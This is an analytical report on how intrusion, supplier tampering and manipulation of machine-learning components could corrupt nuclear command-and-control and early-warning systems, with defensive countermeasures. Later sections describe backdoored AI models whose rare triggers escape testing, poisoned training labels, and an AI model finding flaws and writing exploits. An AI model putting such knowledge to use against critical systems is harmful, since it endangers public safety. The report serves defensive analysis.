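# Cyber Intrusion, Spoofing and Adversarial Manipulation of AI-Enabled Nuclear Command Systems

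## How nuclear command systems work and where machine learning enters

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the people, sensors, networks and procedures that connect a country's leaders to its nuclear forces. A government uses NC3 to detect a missile attack, weigh a response and send orders to submarines, bombers and missile crews. These tasks all depend on information, so an adversary who could put false information into the system might do great damage without touching a weapon. Leaders could believe in an attack that is not happening, miss a real one, or lose confidence that their own forces would receive an order. The older ways to insert false information are breaking into computers, faking signals and tampering with software. Machine learning, in which a program works out its rules from examples, gives adversaries more ways to do it.

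Most public knowledge of NC3 concerns the United States. *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, a primer from the Institute for Security and Technology (Cortino and Murphy, 2026), counts more than 250 components in the American system, including satellites, radars, command posts, land lines and receivers aboard bombers. Separate military programmes added these from the 1950s onwards, without an overall design.

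The U.S. Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3*, a chapter of the Pentagon's 2020 handbook on nuclear matters, gives the system five functions. Cortino and Murphy explain them roughly as follows:

- **Situation monitoring:** collecting and assessing information about friendly and hostile forces, from sensors, field commanders, intelligence and open sources.
- **Planning:** drawing up and revising plans for the use of nuclear weapons and other forces.
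- **Decision-making:** the review and consultation that take place when leaders consider using or moving nuclear weapons.
- **Force direction:** carrying out decisions to use weapons, to stop using them or to disable them, while preventing unauthorised use.
- **Force management:** assigning, training, deploying and maintaining the forces.

Another official wording, from the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, puts detecting and characterising attacks first. Hays (2026) quotes it in *On the Precipice*, a study of NC3 modernisation for the Federation of American Scientists.

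Nuclear command systems must meet two demands. Forces must always be able to carry out a president's launch order, even during a nuclear attack, and no weapon may ever go off by accident or without the president's authority. Specialists call this pair the always/never requirement, or positive and negative control. The two demands conflict, since each extra code or lock lowers the chance of an unauthorised launch but raises the chance that a genuine order can't be carried out. Much of the danger from manipulation lies in a case that neither demand covers, in which the president gives an authentic order because of a false warning. That order would break no rule, and every lock and code would work as designed.

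### From a launch to an order

Infrared satellites detect the heat of a long-range missile's motor within minutes of lift-off. Once the motor burns out, ground radars take over the tracking. The United States has these radars in Alaska, California, Massachusetts, Greenland and Britain, among other places. The Department of Defense wants evidence of the same event from both heat and reflected radio waves, which analysts call dual phenomenology.

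The handbook divides what happens next into four steps. *Surveillance* covers detection and the first processing of the data. In *correlation*, computers and analysts combine reports from different sensors with intelligence about hostile forces. In *warning*, automated displays show the result, and staff then confirm it by voice with the sensor sites. *Assessment* is a judgement about whether an attack is in progress. For North America, the commander of NORAD, the joint American and Canadian aerospace command, makes this judgement and decides how far to trust the sensor data. US Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, validates missile warnings for other regions.

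The assessment then travels up through a series of emergency conference calls. Hays describes early calls to examine the warning data, later ones that bring in the president, the Secretary of Defense and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and a final one to oversee the transmission of orders. An intercontinental missile may allow 15 to 30 minutes for the whole process, and a missile from a nearby submarine only a few.

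In the United States, only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons. A military aide carries the war plans and communications equipment in a briefcase, and the president proves his identity with codes on a card. He can choose a prepared option, choose a more limited one that planners have adapted to the crisis, or wait. The United States deliberately leaves unclear whether it would retaliate before the warheads land (launch on warning), after the first explosions, or only once the attack is over.

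If the president decides to strike, the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon sends the order to the forces in a short authenticated message called an emergency action message. It is sent simultaneously by ordinary radio, by satellite, and from aircraft trailing long antennas, whose very low-frequency signals reach submerged submarines. Crews check the message against sealed codes, two people must act together, and most weapons have an electronic lock that needs a separate code. If the ground centres are out of action, airborne command posts can take over.

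People are involved at every stage of this chain, but the NORAD commander sees only a display of data that several programs have already sorted, merged and filtered.

### Classifiers, thresholds and the two kinds of error

Classification is one of the most common jobs for such a program. It means assigning an input, such as a moving point on a radar, to a category, such as "missile" or "background". Programmers can write the rules for doing this by hand. Mishra and Reiner (2025) report in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* that missile-warning systems rely on rule-based programs, and that planners have historically preferred them because their reasoning is predictable and can be checked.

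A machine-learning classifier gets its rules from training data. Engineers collect many examples and label each one with the right answer. The program uses a large set of adjustable numbers to produce an answer for each example, compares that answer with the label, and shifts the numbers slightly to reduce the error. After many rounds, it can usually classify inputs correctly if they resemble its examples. In deep learning, the form behind most recent progress, the numbers are arranged in many layers, and nobody can simply read off the rule the program has learned.

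The classifier normally outputs a score, say between 0 and 1, and somebody has to choose the threshold above which a score raises an alarm. A higher threshold produces fewer false alarms but misses more launches. Suppose a network records 100 real missile launches and 100,000 harmless events, such as fires and sunlight glinting off clouds. At a low threshold, the classifier flags 99 of the launches and 1 per cent of the harmless events. That makes 1,000 false positives, so about one alarm in eleven is real. At a higher threshold, it flags only 0.1 per cent of the harmless events, which makes 100 false positives, but it catches only 90 launches. Nearly half of the alarms are now real, but the number of false negatives, launches that raised no alarm, has risen from one to ten.

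Moving the threshold reduces one type of error but increases the other. Reducing both requires better sensors, data or models. A second sensor can greatly reduce false alarms if its errors are independent of the first's. If it also flags 1 per cent of harmless events, requiring both sensors to agree would cut the 1,000 false alarms to ten. An adversary who could fool both sensors at once would remove that advantage.

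The example is easier than the real problem in one respect, because it contains 100 true cases, whereas nobody has ever recorded a large nuclear missile attack. Developers must train and test on missile trials, space launches and simulations, which may not resemble an actual attack. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) reports on a workshop of 30 nuclear and AI specialists, who thought AI most useful where stakes are low, real data exist and people can check the output, and most dangerous where those conditions do not hold.

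### How much AI the American system contains

Accounts of AI in NC3 can seem to contradict each other, largely because "AI" can mean anything from hand-written rules to chatbots. In the broad sense, NC3 has used AI for decades. Hays traces automation back to SAGE, the 1950s air-defence network whose computers processed radar data, and to 1970s satellites that automatically recognised the infrared signatures of missiles. The specialists at the workshop agreed that AI was already in parts of the system, chiefly early warning and signal processing, but they mostly meant older, rule-based AI, such as that used to merge data for tactical warning. Mishra and Reiner also cite Pathfinder, a NORAD tool that fuses data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors into one picture. In November 2026, Agahi's *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* still described American early warning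 as semi-automated, with human operators interpreting the incoming data. None of these accounts identifies a learned classifier that determines which tracks count as missiles in live missile warning.

In 2024, though, the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing such a classifier for the US Space Force, using machine learning to filter out false missile tracks based on an object's speed, shape and altitude. Agahi reports that in September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced plans for technology that would combine satellite, radar and intelligence data and identify connections that analysts might miss. The 2018 Nuclear Posture Review did not mention AI directly, but in March 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then the head of Strategic Command, told the Senate that the command would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making", with a human "in the loop" for every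 action critical to informing or executing a presidential decision on nuclear use.

There is less evidence beyond this. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, think it highly likely that the integration of cutting-edge AI is already under way. They cite official statements and the work of OpenAI and Anthropic with the US nuclear weapons laboratories and the agency that oversees them. This is weak evidence. The laboratories do research, and a language model that helps a physicist at Los Alamos does not show that AI is used in the warning displays at NORAD. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, a commentary of September 2026, also says AI is moving into intelligence analysis, targeting and decision support across the "nuclear enterprise", but it names no system, and the nuclear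 enterprise is much larger than NC3. It makes a stronger argument that a human in the loop may have little control if they depend on a machine's assessment and have no time to check it.

Adoption has been slow because much of the equipment is too old to run modern AI, as the workshop participants noted, and because, as Hays writes, the United States has made no explicit policy decision to put AI into the critical decision nodes of NC3. The participants also knew of no agreed American method for judging proposals to add it. The modernisation now in progress will remove the technical obstacle first, and without such a method, AI could be added gradually through software upgrades.

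### Other nuclear-armed states

The record is far poorer for other nuclear-armed states, and it describes the structure of their command systems better than the software. Saltini and colleagues group Russia with the United States because both run vast Cold War-era networks that link hundreds of ground, space and airborne nodes under a single decision-maker. China's system is simpler and has less old hardware to retrofit, so China can adopt new technology faster. This makes its position on AI important and also hard to know.

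India and Pakistan have smaller, more centralised arrangements under collective bodies. India's prime minister chairs the political council of its Nuclear Command Authority. Pakistan's prime minister leads its National Command Authority, but a military-run secretariat, the Strategic Plans Division, handles nuclear matters in practice. Both countries keep their command hubs close to the political centre, which Saltini and colleagues see as risking single points of failure. An intruder would have fewer hubs to attack, but compromising any one of them would do more damage.

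Four of the five major nuclear powers have declared that humans will keep control of nuclear decisions, but according to the Federation of American Scientists, they have not agreed on what this means in practice. The workshop participants also worried that states may assume the worst about what they don't know, for example that a rival has connected its early warning system directly to its launchers. Findings about American systems should therefore be applied to other countries with caution, and a lack of public information doesn't show what those countries have or haven't built.

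### Secrecy, availability and integrity

Computer security specialists sort attacks by what they damage. An attack on *confidentiality* lets an outsider read secret information, such as a war plan or the layout of a network. An attack on *availability* stops information from arriving, for example by jamming a radio link or crashing a server. An attack on *integrity* changes information so that it still arrives and looks normal but is false. Hays lists protecting all three among the basic requirements of NC3.

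Theft of secrets doesn't directly break either half of the always/never requirement, though an intruder may learn from the secrets how to do so later. Loss of availability threatens "always", because a submarine cannot obey an order it never receives. Such a loss is usually easy to notice, and an operator whose screen goes dead can switch to another route, of which the American system has many. In a crisis, however, a dead screen is also dangerous because leaders may take it for the start of an attack.

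Integrity is the hardest to defend, because the operator may have no reason to look for an alternative. An attacker could prevent retaliation by causing a false negative, or prompt it by causing a false positive. Machine learning also affects integrity the most, because a learned classifier adds new places to tamper, in the training data and in the model itself, and can fail on an altered input that would not deceive a person. The table follows the chain from sensor to order and lists a basic countermeasure for each point of entry.

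| Place | How false information enters | Possible effect | Basic countermeasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor | A fake or distorted signal reaches a satellite or radar | False alarm, or a missed launch | A second sensor that relies on different physics |
| Training data | Someone adds, removes or mislabels examples | The classifier learns the wrong rule | Records of where data came from; tests on separately held data |
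| Supplier | A part, program or model contains tampering before delivery | Hidden faults or hidden behaviour | Inspection, signed software, more than one supplier |
| Network | An intruder alters, delays or repeats messages | Command centres work from different pictures | Authentication of messages; independent routes |
| Display | The screen departs from the underlying data | Operators trust a false picture | A separate readout; a voice call to the sensor site |
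| Advice | False reports or planted text distort a decision aid's summary | Leaders weigh the wrong options | Analysts who check the summary against original reports |
| Order | A forged or altered message reaches the forces | Confusion, delay or an attempted unauthorised launch | Secret codes, two-person checks and locks on weapons |

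## Intrusion into warning and communications networks

Intrusion means unauthorised access to a computer or network. To put false information in front of a commander, intruders must gain that access, stay hidden long enough to use it, learn how the system works, and cause an effect they can predict.

Intruders may get in through a software flaw, a stolen password, a tampered component or an insider. Defenders limit entry by removing unneeded connections, fixing flaws and checking identities. Staying in can be harder than getting in, because a foothold gained in peacetime may have to survive years of software updates and machine replacements before a crisis. Defenders watch for unusual traffic and reinstall software from trusted copies. Intruders also need to know the staff's routines as well as the code, such as whether someone would phone a radar site to check an altered reading. Their attack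 has to work the first time, on equipment they can't freely experiment with. Independent sensors and voice checks make success much less likely.

### Air gaps

An air gap is the absence of any connection between a computer and outside networks. It keeps out attackers who work only over the internet and hampers malicious software that is already inside. Lindsay (2019), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons*, notes that a sensitive operation needs progress reports and a way to send the attack code new instructions. Behind an air gap, the code may have to run without either.

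But people or equipment still have to bring information into an isolated system. In 2008 an infected flash drive led to a major compromise of classified US military networks, according to the Defense Science Board's *Resilient Military Systems and the Advanced Cyber Threat* (2013), a study by a panel that advises the Pentagon. The board also describes a Soviet operation that began in the late 1970s and captured every keystroke on 16 electric typewriters in American diplomatic buildings. The typewriters were not connected to any computer network, and the United States learned of the operation only from a friendly intelligence service.

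Some air gaps also exist only part of the time. A submerged submarine has very little contact with the outside world, but *Cybersecurity of Nuclear Weapons Systems*, a Chatham House paper (Unal and Lewis, 2018), points out that it could be breached while docked for maintenance. Isolated systems therefore need rules for everything that crosses the gap, such as scanning removable drives and keeping maintenance laptops off other networks. Warning systems can't be fully isolated because they must receive signals from distant sensors.

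### Schneider's network argument

Schneider (2026), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, argues that the shape of a nuclear command network determines which parts are worth attacking. The network consists of nodes, such as satellites, radars and command posts, joined by links, and a node with many links is called a hub. A network of small nodes with several routes between them can keep working after losing many nodes, whereas one that depends on a few large hubs can fail after losing one or two. Governments still build hubs because they are efficient and make control easier, which matters a great deal for nuclear orders.

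Missile warning has moved towards a more resilient design. For most of the nuclear age, it depended on a few satellites. The United States now uses many more sensors, and an intruder would need a different way into each type. Software can also compare the sensors' readings and discard one that doesn't match the others.

Warning networks increasingly compare data from different sensors in large central processing hubs, which can undo the benefit of having many sensors. Suppose, for illustration, that an intruder has a 10 per cent chance of corrupting any one sensor and must corrupt four for a false picture to survive the comparison. If the four attempts are independent, the chance of success is one in 10,000. If all four sensors send their data through one hub, and the intruder has the same 10 per cent chance of corrupting that hub, the chance of success rises to one in ten.

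The same problem affects dual phenomenology. Agreement between satellite and radar data proves little if someone altered both after they left the sensors. Unal and Lewis warn that a compromise of key nodes in the American warning network would at least make operators lose confidence in this check. A voice call to the radar site, or a separate feed of its raw data, restores some of that confidence because it bypasses the hub.

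Schneider then considers entanglement, the sharing of links and hubs between nuclear and conventional forces. In a conventional war, one side may attack a shared hub only to hamper the other's aircraft and ships, but the victim may conclude that the attacker is trying to disable its nuclear forces.

Networks fall into four cases, depending on how many hubs they have and whether conventional forces share them. If a few large hubs serve only nuclear forces, an attacker knows what to hit and can expect a large effect, so the temptation to strike deliberately is greatest. If a few large hubs also serve conventional forces, the main danger is inadvertent escalation, in which a conventional operation leads to nuclear use that neither side had planned. If many small nodes are shared with conventional forces, no single node is a tempting target, but the network is so complex that the main danger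 is accidental nuclear use, which nobody chose. Many small nodes reserved for nuclear forces are the most resilient arrangement, but also the least efficient and most expensive.

The logic is that an attacker's certainty encourages deliberate use, while uncertainty on either side makes misjudgement and accidents more likely. Real systems don't fit a single case. American sensors are numerous and often shared, processing hubs are fewer, and the command posts that can issue orders are fewer still. Schneider considers these command posts the most dangerous targets and the hardest to reach.

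An intruder might attack a processing hub in three ways. Cutting its electricity or cooling would probably have only a short effect, because such sites should have backups. Breaking in through its cables or radio links is difficult and often requires physical access or a position within range. The intruder could also insert or alter data, which Schneider thinks is both the most likely danger and the worst. A small change could make operators doubt everything on their screens, particularly if they don't understand the algorithms that sort the data.

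Schneider deduces this from network theory, and her claim about likelihood is the weakest part. She criticises earlier work for resting on unfounded hypotheses, yet her own four cases are also hypotheses, which she illustrates but doesn't test against real intrusions. She also notes that people have so far tended to be very cautious about nuclear false alarms, which suggests that corrupted data is less likely to lead quickly to a launch. The practical advice applies whatever the likelihood. States can duplicate their hubs, which costs more, or heavily defend a few, which is cheaper but relies on a defence that nobody can prove will hold. Either way, they need manual methods for when people stop trusting the data.

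### How hard an intrusion would be

The Defense Science Board based its 2013 warning partly on military exercises. Small "red teams", specialists who play the attacker, used tools that anyone could download. They usually caused so much disruption that the organisers had to restart the exercise without the intrusion. The board divided real attackers into six tiers, from those who exploit known flaws to those who can spend billions of dollars and many years creating flaws in well-protected systems. It named the United States, China and Russia as examples of the top tier. It found that most American nuclear systems had not undergone an end-to-end assessment against a top-tier attack.

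The exercises tested military networks in general, and the study doesn't describe a red team taking over nuclear command. A missing assessment shows that officials didn't know how secure the systems were, not that the systems were insecure. The board also acknowledged that testing can reveal weaknesses but can't prove that a system is secure.

The board wanted Strategic Command to make sure that nuclear forces and their communications would survive a top-tier attack. It also wanted a small set of conventional forces separated from general military networks. Federal News Network reported that a 2017 follow-up study advised against making new nuclear weapons systems "networked by default". Schneider's logic implies that separation alone could help an attacker by making the nuclear network easier to identify. Separation works best when the network also has spare hubs and routes.

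*Nuclear Weapons in the New Cyber Age* (Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer, 2018), a study for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, goes further than the board. It concludes that governments can't assume that any nuclear system with digital parts is free from compromise, and that technical defences alone will never give enough confidence. Unal and Lewis list 13 exposed areas that an intruder could target, including links between command centres, data sent from missiles in flight, weather information and the positioning data that submarines use, though the list doesn't show that an attack on any of them would succeed.

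Lindsay finds that such an intrusion would be extremely difficult for the attacker. It would require long reconnaissance, specialists in the enemy's particular equipment, and rehearsals good enough to persuade commanders that the operation would work. The attacker would also have to predict how the enemy's staff would behave once their systems began to fail. Almost every cyber operation needs custom work for a new target, whereas engineers can test a warhead design and then trust every copy. Stuxnet, the program that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment, took years to prepare, even though a fuel plant should be easier to penetrate than the command system of a working arsenal.

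An attacker would also want other forces in reserve in case the victim discovered the operation. Lindsay therefore expects intrusions into NC3 to come mainly from other nuclear powers, and thinks non-state groups are unlikely to have much capability. He worries most about a state with a small arsenal and weak cyber defences facing a strong nuclear power with good hackers, such as North Korea facing the United States.

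These positions conflict less than they seem to. The board asked whether the United States can be confident that its systems would work under attack, while Lindsay asks whether an attacker can be confident of controlling them. The answer to both questions may be no. A precise, covert takeover would then be improbable, but a botched intrusion could still cause an unintended fault. Lindsay acknowledges that risk and includes accidental launch caused by malfunctioning attack code among 21 ways cyber operations could lead to nuclear escalation, all of which he considers very unlikely.

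### What the public record shows

Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer wrote in September 2018 that nobody had publicly disclosed a cyberattack on a nuclear weapons system. Schneider's 2026 article doesn't describe a confirmed intrusion into operational NC3 either. The known cases involve related military targets outside NC3, including the 2008 flash-drive compromise, large thefts of weapon design data from the Pentagon and its contractors, and press reports that hackers got into German Patriot air-defence missiles stationed in Turkey in 2015.

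Writers on the subject often cite malfunctions where examples of intrusion are lacking. In 1980 a faulty computer chip produced a false warning of missiles heading for the United States, and in 2010 a hardware failure took 50 nuclear-armed missiles in Wyoming offline for nearly an hour. Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer argue that an attacker could cause similar events deliberately. These incidents show what a fault can do, but not that an outsider could have caused it.

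There is better evidence that states have wanted this ability. Lindsay cites Canopy Wing, a Cold War programme in which the United States planned to use electronic warfare and information operations to degrade Soviet nuclear and conventional command. Warsaw Pact officials learned of it through spies and were alarmed.

The lack of confirmed cases could mean that nobody has entered these systems, that governments have kept intrusions secret, or that intrusions have gone undetected. A government that finds an intruder has good reason not to reveal a weakness in its deterrent. The intruder's government also has to keep quiet, because the victim would otherwise fix the vulnerability. Some intrusions may be unknown even to the victim, since the Defense Science Board found that malicious code often sits in a network for a year or more before anyone notices it.

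### AI and the search for software flaws

Much of the work Lindsay describes requires scarce experts, but in 2026 AI made one part of it far easier. On 7 April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model, and initially gave access only to selected companies and open-source developers so they could repair important software first.

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's own tests, the model found previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser and wrote working exploits (programs or inputs that take advantage of a flaw). One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. The search that found it, along with several dozen other problems, cost less than $20,000. An earlier Anthropic model had produced working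 exploits for the Firefox browser only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 in a repeat of the experiment. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, which compared results from about fifteen benchmarks, also concluded that the model was a major advance in writing exploits.

The model found flaws in the Linux kernel that an attacker could trigger remotely, but several thousand scans produced no working remote exploit because Linux has several layers of defence. It did better when it started with an ordinary user account on the machine. Carlini and colleagues conclude that hard barriers remain useful, but that defences which only make an attack tedious may lose much of their value because a model can work through tedious steps quickly.

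A real operation requires many steps in sequence. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed it in three of ten attempts. It failed a second simulation involving industrial control equipment, but it got stuck in the ordinary office computers, so the result revealed little about its skill with that equipment. *UK AISI Appraisal Finds Frontier AI Exceeds Autonomous Cybersecurity Benchmarks*, by Tech Jack Solutions, reports that by 13 May Mythos Preview had completed that simulation too, in about three of ten attempts. These figures are from spring 2026, and later models are stronger.

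Defenders can use the same abilities. In two weeks, staff at AISI used several AI models to find and fix real faults in a test version of their research platform. Anthropic reports that Pacific Northwest National Laboratory used Claude to imitate attacks on a model of a water-treatment plant, so that engineers could change the defences and run the same attacks again.

Whether attackers or defenders gain more depends largely on how fast defenders can fix flaws. Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to benefit most in the long run, because they can remove flaws before releasing software, but they warn of a difficult transition. When they wrote, developers had fully patched fewer than 1 per cent of the flaws the model had found. Krishnan (2026), in *Anthropic’s Nuclear Bomb*, doubts that repairs can catch up soon, because an attacker needs only one usable flaw, while defenders must fix them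 all through slow procurement and approval processes.

### From commercial software to nuclear command

Old military systems differ from browsers in ways that help the defender. Anthropic's researchers could run their target software thousands of times and see at once whether an attack had worked. Someone attacking a foreign warning centre might have no copy of its software and no way to check whether an attack had succeeded. AISI gave the model access to its simulated network at the start, included no active defenders, and imposed no penalty for setting off alarms. An intruder into NC3 would first have to gain access and would need to avoid detection.

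However, obscurity offers less protection than it used to. Carlini and colleagues found that Mythos Preview could reconstruct plausible source code from closed-source programs. It then found flaws in closed operating systems and smartphone firmware. An intruder who had stolen a copy of a specialised military program could try the same method, and the thefts from contractors suggest that such copies may exist. Old equipment may have few connections, but it may also be hard to repair or replace. Dunnmon (2016) quotes Admiral Cecil Haney, then the head of Strategic Command, as saying that the ageing NC3 system still did its job but that the risk to its mission was rising.

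Understanding the target is still the largest obstacle for attackers. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) describes a review by the security company Kaspersky of about forty attacks on industrial organisations in the second quarter of 2026. Only a handful reached the machinery, and the difference was whether the attackers understood it well enough to break it. AI can help attackers gain that understanding by explaining manuals and code, but it is much less able to reveal unwritten staff routines or provide the realistic rehearsal that Lindsay considers essential.

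The carry-over is therefore likely to be greatest where NC3 uses ordinary commercial software, including in processing hubs and their supporting computers. It is probably smallest in old, isolated equipment with unusual software, although nobody has published a test on such equipment. Governments have an advantage if they use it, because they can search their own source code on test copies that outsiders don't have. Fixing a flaw may still take time, since engineers must check that the repair hasn't broken a system that has to work at all times. For systems that operators can't patch in time, Krishnan recommends redundancy and manual fallbacks. In a warning centre, that could mean a second route for sensor data and staff who regularly practise working without the main display.

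## Compromise through suppliers, commercial software and AI components

An intruder who can't break into a warning centre may be able to break into a company that supplies it. In a supply-chain compromise, someone tampers with a component, program, dataset or model before the customer receives it. Air gaps and guards offer little protection, because the customer brings the tampered item inside and installs it.

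The method also works on physical goods. In September 2024, Hezbollah members' pagers exploded almost simultaneously, and walkie-talkies exploded the next day. Someone had hidden explosives in both before delivery. In *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies*, Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025) cite the attack as a deep penetration of a commercial supply chain. They interviewed 32 specialists for the Nuclear Threat Initiative and concluded that nuclear security is increasingly entangled with private-sector technology.

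### From the factory to the warning centre

A program that sorts radar tracks, for example, would run on chips that one company designs and another manufactures, often in a different country. Someone at either company could add a hidden circuit, and a distributor could substitute a counterfeit part. Buyers can use vetted factories and inspect samples, but a small change is hard to find among billions of transistors.

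The program's developers may have written only a fraction of its code. The rest comes from libraries, which are ready-made software for routine jobs such as reading files or keeping time. The person who maintains a library could add harmful code, or someone could steal that person's password and add it. Developers can reduce the risk by staying on a version they have examined and reviewing the changes before they accept a new one.

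If the program uses machine learning, it also needs labelled examples. Labelling is slow, so companies often outsource it, and a contractor's employee could deliberately mislabel a few chosen cases. A second team that relabels a random sample will catch widespread tampering but may miss a handful of altered examples. Many developers also start from a pretrained model, which another organisation has trained on general data, and adjust it with their own data. Any hidden behaviour in the original model may survive the adjustment.

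The risk continues after delivery. Updates replace parts of the program, and technicians connect diagnostic tools that can often change settings as well as read them. If the program runs on a cloud service, the provider's staff and software control the machines it runs on. Operators can check updates on a test system, reserve some diagnostic tools for specific equipment and keep sensitive programs on government-run computers.

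A saboteur in a chip factory rarely knows which chips will end up in a warning centre, or how the surrounding equipment will respond when one malfunctions. Specialised suppliers make targeting easier because their customers are known, but governments can also vet them more easily.

### How one component can defeat several backups

A backup protects a system only if it doesn't fail for the same reason as the part it replaces. Suppose a radio link and its backup each have a 1 per cent chance of failing when needed. If the failures are independent, both links fail together once in 10,000 times. But suppose both use the same type of chip, and there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that someone has tampered with it in a way that stops every link using it. The chance of losing both links rises to about 11 in 10,000. Adding a third link with the same chip lowers the chance of losing all the links only to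 about 10 in 10,000, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from the chip.

When a single cause makes several components fail, engineers call it common-cause failure. Sabotage makes it worse, because worn-out parts tend to fail at different times, while an attacker can make every copy fail at once. Common-cause failure can also undermine dual phenomenology, the practice of confirming an attack with two independent types of sensor. If the satellite ground stations and the radars use the same timekeeping library, one flaw could corrupt both sets of data.

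In 2010, a single fault cut off contact with 50 missiles in Wyoming. A Chatham House paper on NATO's command systems cites reports that routine vibration and heat had dislodged a circuit card. Operators can find shared dependencies in advance by tracing each backup's parts through the suppliers' own suppliers, and by switching off shared components in exercises to see what else stops working.

### SolarWinds, 2020

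The best-known supply-chain compromise reached the agency that looks after American nuclear warheads. SolarWinds, a Texas company, sold Orion, a program that many federal agencies used to monitor their networks. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, described the operation in *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private-Sector Response* (2021). Intruders first inserted test code into Orion as a dry run. From February 2020 they hid a backdoor in a file that SolarWinds unknowingly sent out in its regular updates.

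Nearly 18,000 customers received a compromised update. The intruders then exploited a smaller group of valuable targets, mainly for espionage. The security company FireEye detected an intrusion into its own systems in November 2020, about nine months after the tampering began. The US government later identified the intruders as Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service, according to GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2022).

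The affected organisations included the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy that designs, produces and maintains warheads. A department spokeswoman confirmed in The Hill's *Energy Dept., nuclear agency breached as part of massive cyberattack* that the operation had affected NNSA business networks. In the department's *DOE Update on Cyber Incident Related to Solar Winds Compromise* (2020), she said the malware was "isolated to business networks only" and had not affected the department's essential national security functions, including NNSA's. E&E News' *‘This is bad.’ Hacking chaos engulfs FERC, DOE, Microsoft*, citing Politico, reported that the campaign had also hit the Sandia and Los Alamos laboratories, which work on nuclear weapons.

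The department made its statement on 18 December 2020, while the investigation was still under way. GAO found that agencies had kept different amounts of data, which limited the evidence they could collect. Even so, the public record shows access only to business networks. NNSA doesn't run the warning sensors or send launch orders, which are military tasks, so the case is not evidence of access to NC3.

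### SharePoint, 2025

In July 2025 intruders exploited flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's program for storing and sharing documents. Many organisations were exposed because they ran the same flawed software on their own servers; nobody had tampered with it before delivery. *Chinese hackers breach NNSA software, Microsoft says* (Salem, 2025) reports that Microsoft named three Chinese groups that had exploited the flaws from as early as 7 July, and that the campaign affected around 400 organisations.

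*Microsoft SharePoint vulnerability impacts U.S. nuclear agency systems* (2025) quotes the Department of Energy as saying that an attack exploiting a SharePoint vulnerability reached "a very small number of systems" on 18 July, including some at the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA). The department said its wide use of Microsoft's cloud service had limited the damage. Bloomberg Law's *Nuclear Weapons Agency Breached in Microsoft SharePoint Hack* (2025) cites an unnamed source as saying that the attack was not known to have compromised any sensitive or classified information.

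Intruders also used flaws in SharePoint to enter the Kansas City National Security Campus, which according to NNSA makes over 80 per cent of the non-nuclear components for American nuclear weapons. Eberly, in *U.S. Nuclear Supply Chain Exposed in Cyberattack on Key Facility*, dates the intrusion to July and says the attackers reportedly reached only IT systems. Slashdot's *Foreign Hackers Breached a US Nuclear Weapons Plant Via SharePoint Flaws*, which quotes a report by CSO Online, dates it to August and mentions possible links to Chinese state hackers or Russian criminals.

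This intrusion is more worrying than a breach of an ordinary office because someone who moved from the plant's office computers into its design or production systems might be able to alter weapon parts. The accounts don't describe that happening, and the SharePoint intrusions are not evidence of access to NC3. Plants can reduce the risk by separating production machines from office networks and comparing finished parts with protected copies of their designs.

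### Why AI components are harder to check

Engineers can't read a trained model as they would a program's source code, because the model is mostly a file of numbers called weights. Its origin is also hard to verify. A digital fingerprint can show that the file hasn't changed since its release, but not which data the supplier used to train the model, who labelled that data or whether the model began as a copy of another.

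AI components are also harder to check after an update than ordinary software. An ordinary patch may change a few lines, which engineers can compare with the old version. In a 2026 order in a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*), Judge Rita Lin recorded that developers can't update Claude, Anthropic's model, in this way. They must train a new model to replace the old one. A replacement classifier could score better overall and still fail on tracks that its predecessor handled correctly, so the operator would have to repeat every important test.

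Lin found it undisputed that Claude's weights don't change once installed on Pentagon systems, and that Anthropic can't access, alter or shut down the model there. This addresses the concern about remote interference, but someone could still have tampered with the model before delivery.

The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new Claude model before use, with prompts that imitate real tasks. These tests are good at finding common faults but likely to miss a backdoor with a rare trigger. If one input in a billion sets off the hidden behaviour, a million random tests have about a 1-in-1,000 chance of triggering it. Testers can improve the odds by searching for suspicious behaviour rather than choosing inputs at random, but a clean result doesn't prove that the model has no backdoor.

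### What each defence misses

| Defence | What it does | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Signed software | Shows who released a file and whether anyone has changed it since | Tampering before the supplier signs the file |
| Component inventory | Lists the parts of a product, so its owner can find affected systems when a flaw becomes known | Unknown flaws, unlisted parts and tampering inside a listed part |
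| Reproducible builds | Separate teams turn the same source code into a program and check that the results match exactly | Harmful code in the source, or a tampered tool that every team uses |
| Trusted chip production | Vetted staff make chips in a supervised factory | Tampering in the design, or by a vetted insider |
| Independent suppliers | Keeps one supplier's failure from disabling every backup | A part that both suppliers bought from the same third company |
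| Staged updates | Operators try an update on a few machines before installing it everywhere | Code that stays dormant during the trial |

The SolarWinds attack shows why signatures are not enough. The company itself released the tampered updates, so a valid signature would only have confirmed their origin. Reproducible builds might have exposed the change if the other teams had clean source code. Staging the updates would probably not have exposed it, because the backdoor went unnoticed for so long.

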